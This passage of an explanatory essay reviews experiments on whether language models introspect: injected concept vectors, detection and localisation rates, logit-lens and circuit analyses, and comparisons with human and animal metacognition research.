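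The second and third results suggest how Qwen finds the right word. An injected "bread" vector makes words about bread more likely, so a model that keeps writing while the vector is applied will tend to mention bread eventually. A reader learns the concept as soon as the model states it. Detecting the injection is therefore better evidence of privileged access than naming the concept, because the model often answers before its reply contains anything for a reader to interpret.

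### Asking about another model

Even a yes at the very beginning of a reply might not be a detection. Plain questions gave little sign that the injection made models agree with everything. For most of the 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, Qwen almost never said yes under injection. (An exception was whether it had a special interest in fruits, where it said yes 22.7% of the time.)

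Lederman and Mahowald then wrote questions that more closely resembled the original one. They told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands. At one of the layers and strengths where detection worked best, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. At the same settings, it said 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it detected injected thoughts, but they suggest that some of those detections come from a tendency to go along with strange scenarios.

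The researchers also showed the models a transcript of the experiment with a different AI model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. The models had no evidence either way, so they had no reason to say yes more often when they had received an injection themselves. At many layers, they said yes about as often as when asked about themselves. At some early layers, they said yes much less often about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states.

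They later lost confidence in this reading. The question about another model came with a transcript, which made the prompt longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about a conversation between a researcher and "yourself", detection at the early layers fell to a similar level. The gap therefore seemed to depend on prompt length rather than on which model the question was about. They also tried a short question about another model called "Chat". Qwen said yes to it far more often than to the long version, though in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. The remaining difference partly supports their original reading, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

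An injected model may say yes about another model out of simple agreement, but it may also have noticed something unusual in its own processing and attributed it to the wrong source, much as a person with blocked ears may think everyone else is mumbling. The control would then make the model look worse at detection than it is.

### Unusual states and unusual prompts

A model that responds to anything unusual should also react to a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the hidden states unchanged and put a series of instructions such as "You are obsessed with sushi" before the usual question. When models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real one, 49% of gaslight trials and none of the ordinary trials.

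Those answers are partly defensible. A model that has just read 20 sentences of this kind might reasonably say that the researcher has put a thought in its mind. In another version of the test, the researchers therefore explained the difference and offered three answers. This table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered in one wording of that test:

| What the researchers did | "Thought injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Nothing" |
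|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

Llama attributed injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly. It also recognized only 28% of the manipulated prompts, although the manipulation was plainly visible. A person reading the same prompts would have recognized nearly all of them.

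The answers still contain a little information about the cause. When Llama reported that something had happened, it chose "thought injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. But the results varied a lot between concepts, and with another wording Llama performed near chance. Qwen-3-32B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial and mostly answered that nothing had happened.

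Singh and colleagues conclude that the detections may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities. They couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its hidden states. Lindsey found that Claude models can, to some extent, keep an injected concept separate from text. He injected a word such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence. The models could often copy the sentence correctly and also name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about, so they probably didn't mistake the injection for text. But they might have named the word only because the injection made them more likely to say it, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have identified the word's source.

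### Which sentence was altered?

Asking a model where an injection happened avoids the problem of a general tendency to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first showed how serious this problem can be in a small model. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to detect injections in its first layer with 97% accuracy. But the injection increased the model's score for "yes", relative to "no", by 3.19 when they asked about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength.

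The researchers then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which sentence it was. At the best combination of layer and strength, Llama was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in a later layer.

A reader of the text would have to guess in both tasks, because the sentences are the same wherever the injection is. This makes location one of the clearest cases of privileged access relative to an observer who sees only text. The comparison is different for an observer who can look inside the network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered one from the hidden state at the point where the model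 would answer:

| Stage of training and place of injection | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, first layer | 11.1% | 98.3% |
| Released base model, first layer | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

With an injection in the first layer, the released model has a self-advantage of 78.5 percentage points over a reader, who would be right one time in nine, and −9.5 points over the probe. OLMo therefore has privileged access to the location by Aoki and colleagues' definition, but probably not by Song and colleagues' definition, because the probe does better with a very simple calculation. But the probe had an unfair advantage, since it trained on 288 labeled trials and the model saw no examples.

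The location of an injection also seems easy to detect. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors into untrained networks with random parameters. A probe that read the hidden state just after the list of sentences located the injection 31.5% of the time, and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens. The structure of the network is therefore enough to carry traces of an injection forward. A trained model may pick out the altered sentence as it would a misspelled one, by responding to whatever stands out. This is a real response to an internal state, but it doesn't imply that the model could report other states, such as its reasons for an answer.

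Forcing the model to pick a sentence also makes it impossible to measure how often it reports an injection when there was none. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and allowed "none" as an answer. The models identified the right token between 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labeling the tokens. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" between 63% and 89% of the time.

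The choice of labels strongly affected the results. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in random order, Llama-3.1-8B named a token in 87% of the trials that had no injection. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary concepts. However, the models did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept word in the text instead of injecting it, which makes it less likely that the models were only looking for a word that didn't belong.

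### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can deny an injection even though its hidden states contain signs of one. Lederman and Mahowald looked for such signs with the logit lens. A model normally converts only the hidden states of its last layer into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which roughly shows which words would score highest there.

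They examined trials in which Qwen and Llama said they detected nothing. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. An appendix to the paper gives much larger figures. For unrelated questions with the answer "no", the injection tended to lower the ratio, so a general shift towards "yes" can't explain the rise.

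A large increase may not mean that the model was close to saying yes. If the ratio is normally one to a million, a thousandfold increase brings it only to one to a thousand. But an observer with the logit lens could use the difference to recognize injections that the model denied.

Zou and colleagues found that such denials could come from particular attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. One or two "router heads" in each model helped determine which token the model named, while a separate group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether it named any token at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still carried the injection's location.

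*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which the model answers no by default unless signs of an injection suppress that answer. It concludes that ordinary tests understate how well models can detect injections. Removing a hidden-state direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Lindsey had similarly found that some older Claude models tended not to take part in the experiment and that versions trained not to refuse did better, though several of those versions also had more false alarms.

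Fine-tuning can improve these reports further. According to the same paper, Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. It also named 71.2% of the injected concepts, none of which had appeared in its training. Singh and colleagues object that training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one. For example, if injections make hidden states unusually large, a model could learn to report an injection whenever they exceed a certain size. Someone who saw only the prompt couldn't match the model's accuracy, but someone with access to the hidden states could apply the same rule. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by varying the size of the hidden states without injecting a concept, and by checking whether the trained model also gets better at reporting unaltered states.

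## Would beating every outsider show that a model monitors its own states?

If a model reported injected concepts more accurately than any outsider could, it would have privileged access. But Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation, which means the report must come from processing that represents something about the model's own states, such as that its answer was a guess.

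### Using a state and representing it

Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, so doing well on a task that depends on them doesn't necessarily show introspection. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses hidden states that represent the review's sentiment, but this doesn't show that it has examined those states.

A report about hidden states can be just as simple. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections that someone reading only the prompt would miss, but it merely connects a measurement to a sentence. The metal strip in a thermostat also bends reliably with temperature, and calling it a representation of temperature adds little to that explanation.

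Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

Lindsey sets a similar requirement in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. If an injection makes a model likely to say "love" and someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the injection made that word the most likely. Lindsey instead asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself make a model say yes. He regards the results as indirect evidence that models represent their own states. However, a model using the threshold rule would also say yes.

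### Beating an outsider without self-monitoring

A model can beat an outsider through the silent self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. If it predicts the "o" in its answer by working out "Togo", it has information the outsider lacks, but it only has to represent a country's name, not its own thinking.

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a test of this ability that doesn't ask for a self-report. Researchers showed models multiple-choice questions they had answered before, hid their earlier answers, and told them those answers were wrong. A model that can work out what it said should choose something else. Several models changed their answers more often in this condition than in a control condition where they were told the answer had been lost, but the effect was limited. For two of the four models that provided probabilities, the probabilities also became more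 evenly spread across the options, so these models may have succeeded partly by choosing more randomly. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can work out its earlier answer and avoid it.

A model can also retrieve a stored fact about itself. GPT-4o may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings while it was learning to choose condos for him, and may later have reported this without monitoring any decision. Similarly, a person can know that she is bad with names without observing her memory at work. Lindsey mentions a related case in which the mechanism for detecting whether a model knows of a person or thing seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about them. If so, the model can say whether it knows of someone without inspecting what it has retrieved.

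A model may be able to detect an injection just by reacting to anything unusual. Lindsey considers this a possible explanation of his own results, and it would explain why some models mistook strange prompts for injections. But the ability to tell injections from strange prompts isn't a test of second-order computation either. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them, and that a simple detector could respond only to injections.

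### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists face the same problem with confidence. Someone who is less sure of her wrong answers may be evaluating her decisions, or she may only be reporting how clear the evidence seemed. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how confidence arises:

- First-order: the same internal evidence determines both the answer and the confidence.
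- Postdecisional: more evidence arrives after the answer, and confidence depends on the total.
- Second-order: confidence depends on a separate but related sample of evidence, which the person combines with her own answer to infer how likely she was to decide correctly.

These models make some of the same predictions:

| Pattern in the data | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
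| With a stronger signal, confidence rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence in an answer can fall below 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Giving an answer itself changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

The first-order model also produces the pattern in the top row, which looks like self-monitoring. When the signal is strong, the evidence rarely points the wrong way, and usually only slightly when it does, so errors come with low confidence.

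In the first-order model, a person can't think that her answer is probably wrong, because she would have given the other answer. The second-order model allows this. Suppose she has to say whether some dots are moving left or right, and she is right 84% of the time. She presses "right", but the evidence she uses to judge her confidence gives only a 12% chance that the dots moved right. If the two samples of evidence are independent apart from the true direction, she should combine them by multiplying the odds:

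$$\frac{0.12}{0.88} \times \frac{0.84}{0.16} \approx 0.72$$

Odds of 0.72 to 1 are a probability of 42%. Her answer raised the probability from 12% because it carries information about evidence she can't otherwise consult, but she should still suspect a mistake.

Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when people rated it after answering than when they rated it before. The second-order model predicts this, although people who answer first may also have more time to think before rating their confidence.

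The second-order calculation doesn't require privileged access. Fleming and Daw note that it is equivalent to judging another person's decision. Someone else who glimpsed the dots and saw which button she pressed could combine the two kinds of evidence in the same way. Privileged access doesn't require the second-order calculation either, since a system that uses the threshold rule has privileged access without it.

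The anagram test would be difficult to run on a language model. After answering, the model can reread its answer, and so can any outsider. An improvement in the model's confidence ratings would therefore be interesting only if an outsider who saw the same answer didn't improve as much.

### Monkeys that decline a test

The debate over animal metacognition shows how hard it is to settle this question from behavior. Robert Hampton showed macaques an image and tested after a delay whether they could pick it out. On some trials, they could decline the test and take a less attractive food reward. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that they declined more often after long delays, when they remembered less. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews later experiments in which monkeys also tended to decline when they had been shown no image.

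In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five images in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys were less accurate when the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, and more likely to avoid those tests.

J. David Smith and colleagues argued that such behavior shows uncertainty monitoring. Supporters of this view point to how closely animals' behavior resembles people's in the same tasks. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* describes such similarities in perception and memory experiments with monkeys, dolphins and humans.

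The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied that the animals don't need to represent their own minds. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, so a monkey that only weakly believes an image is the right one may prefer a guaranteed reward to touching it. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, attribute the behavior to first-order estimates of risk. Carruthers also proposed a mechanism that holds back action when competing plans are nearly equal in strength. Critics objected that assessing the products of first-order thinking already counts as metacognition, so part of the dispute is about what the word should mean. Proust (2019) suggests that people may assume metacognition requires second-order representation because of the word's Greek prefix.

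*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes two studies in which researchers claimed to have found neurons that encode confidence, one in rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues and one in monkeys by Kiani and colleagues. The monkeys judged which way dots were moving and could sometimes choose a smaller, guaranteed reward. Kiani's team recorded from a brain area where activity was already known to build up with the evidence for a choice.

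Such recordings show that confidence has a basis in the brain, but they also fit first-order theories. Kepecs and Mainen's model, which the review *Metacognition* summarizes, equates confidence with the evidence for one choice over another. Fleming and Daw cite more informative research, in which brain damage or temporary inactivation of a brain region affected confidence and performance differently in people, monkeys and rodents. This suggests that confidence depends partly on a separate process, but not that the process represents the decision as the animal's own.

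### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

Such experiments are easier to do on a language model because researchers can record and change any part of the network. Atkinson and colleagues did this with the Qwen3-32B model whose choices began to follow its planted preferences before its reports did. Later in training, its reports correlated at .83 with the preferences behind its choices, although no one had trained it to report them.

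The researchers then taught the early and later versions of the model about new characters, one at a time, by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both versions made good choices but only the later version gave accurate reports. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the sets are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the later version and 0.08 for the early one, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

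The contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both the accurate and the inaccurate models. The contributions to choices peaked at the same layer in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers suspect that the inaccurate models stored the preferences too late in the network for the existing reporting mechanisms to use them. In a smaller, 40-layer model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made reports much more accurate than also training the later ones.

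The researchers checked whether the shared parts mattered by switching on only the parts that contributed most to one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices often have a common cause, so the model is less likely to be reporting from a separately stored description of itself. But the common cause could be a single stored fact. If the model has learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, it can use that fact both to choose a condo and to answer a question about his tastes, without representing its own decision-making.

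The measure also can't reliably classify individual models, because similarity varied widely among the accurate ones (standard deviation 0.26). Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for the wrong reasons. All the accurate models in this comparison used the later version of the network and all the inaccurate ones used the earlier version, so some of the difference may come from other effects of the additional training.

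### The circuit behind injection detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. The study broke the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of content, and identified two groups. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", just after the injected layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and different concepts activate different ones. "Gates", in later layers, produce the model's default "No" unless the evidence carriers suppress them.

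The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

- Resetting the top-ranked gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.
- Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

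When the researchers made the model say that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%, so the model identifies concepts largely by other means.

The circuit is more complicated than the threshold rule. The researchers ruled out the size of the injected vector as the explanation. The model also doesn't simply respond to one direction that means "yes". The researchers injected the difference between two easily detected concepts, and then the same vector reversed. The model detected both vectors for 23.3% of such pairs, although opposite vectors can't both push it toward "yes" along a single direction.

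The ability also depends on training. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one response over another. Training on the preferred responses alone didn't produce it. When the researchers repeated the preference training, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they shuffled the preferences.

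None of this shows whether the circuit represents the model's own state. Many of the gates are also active in ordinary text just before or during negative answers, so they may represent "the answer is no" rather than "my processing is normal". The paper acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish simulated introspection from genuine introspection, or even to define the difference.

Singh and colleagues suggest that, for stronger evidence, a feature that represents abnormal processing should respond to various kinds of abnormality, and to the abnormality itself, not just a cue such as the size of a hidden state. The model should also use the feature for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence. Researchers could test this in Gemma by suppressing the gates while it answers trivia questions. If Gemma became less confident, the gates would control more than the answer to one unusual question.

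### Does self-knowledge need an inner monitor?

The demand for second-order computation depends on a particular view of self-knowledge. According to inner-sense theories, people know their own minds by scanning them, somewhat as they perceive the world. According to related theories, they form higher-order thoughts about their mental states. Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that language models have this kind of capacity.

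Other theories explain self-knowledge without a special monitor. Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves using the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If he is right, a model that infers its state from its own words may be doing something close to what people do, even if it has no self-advantage.

Byrne defends a transparency theory, which holds that people can answer questions about their minds by considering the world. To find out whether she believes it will rain, a person considers whether it will rain. This works only for her own beliefs, because she can't learn what someone else believes from her own view of the weather. A model that predicts its answer by silently working it out is doing something similar, so on this theory self-simulation could be a genuine way of knowing one's own mind.

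Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, but they don't think people have that view in mind when they claim models have "introspective awareness". They also admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

For many practical purposes, a reliable self-advantage is enough. If a hospital uses a model's confidence to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check, it benefits from ratings that identify mistakes better than an outsider's would, whether or not the model represents its own uncertainty. But the mechanism matters when conditions change. A detector that relies on the size of hidden states will miss any injection that doesn't change it, and a stored fact about a model's preferences may become false after more training.

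The mechanism also matters for reports that nobody can check, such as a model's claim to be suffering. Atkinson and colleagues' method measures how much a report shares with the behavior it describes, and researchers can use it without knowing whether the report is true or even understanding it. But the team could validate the method only because they had planted the preferences themselves. Nobody can do that for suffering, and it isn't clear which behavior to compare the reports with.
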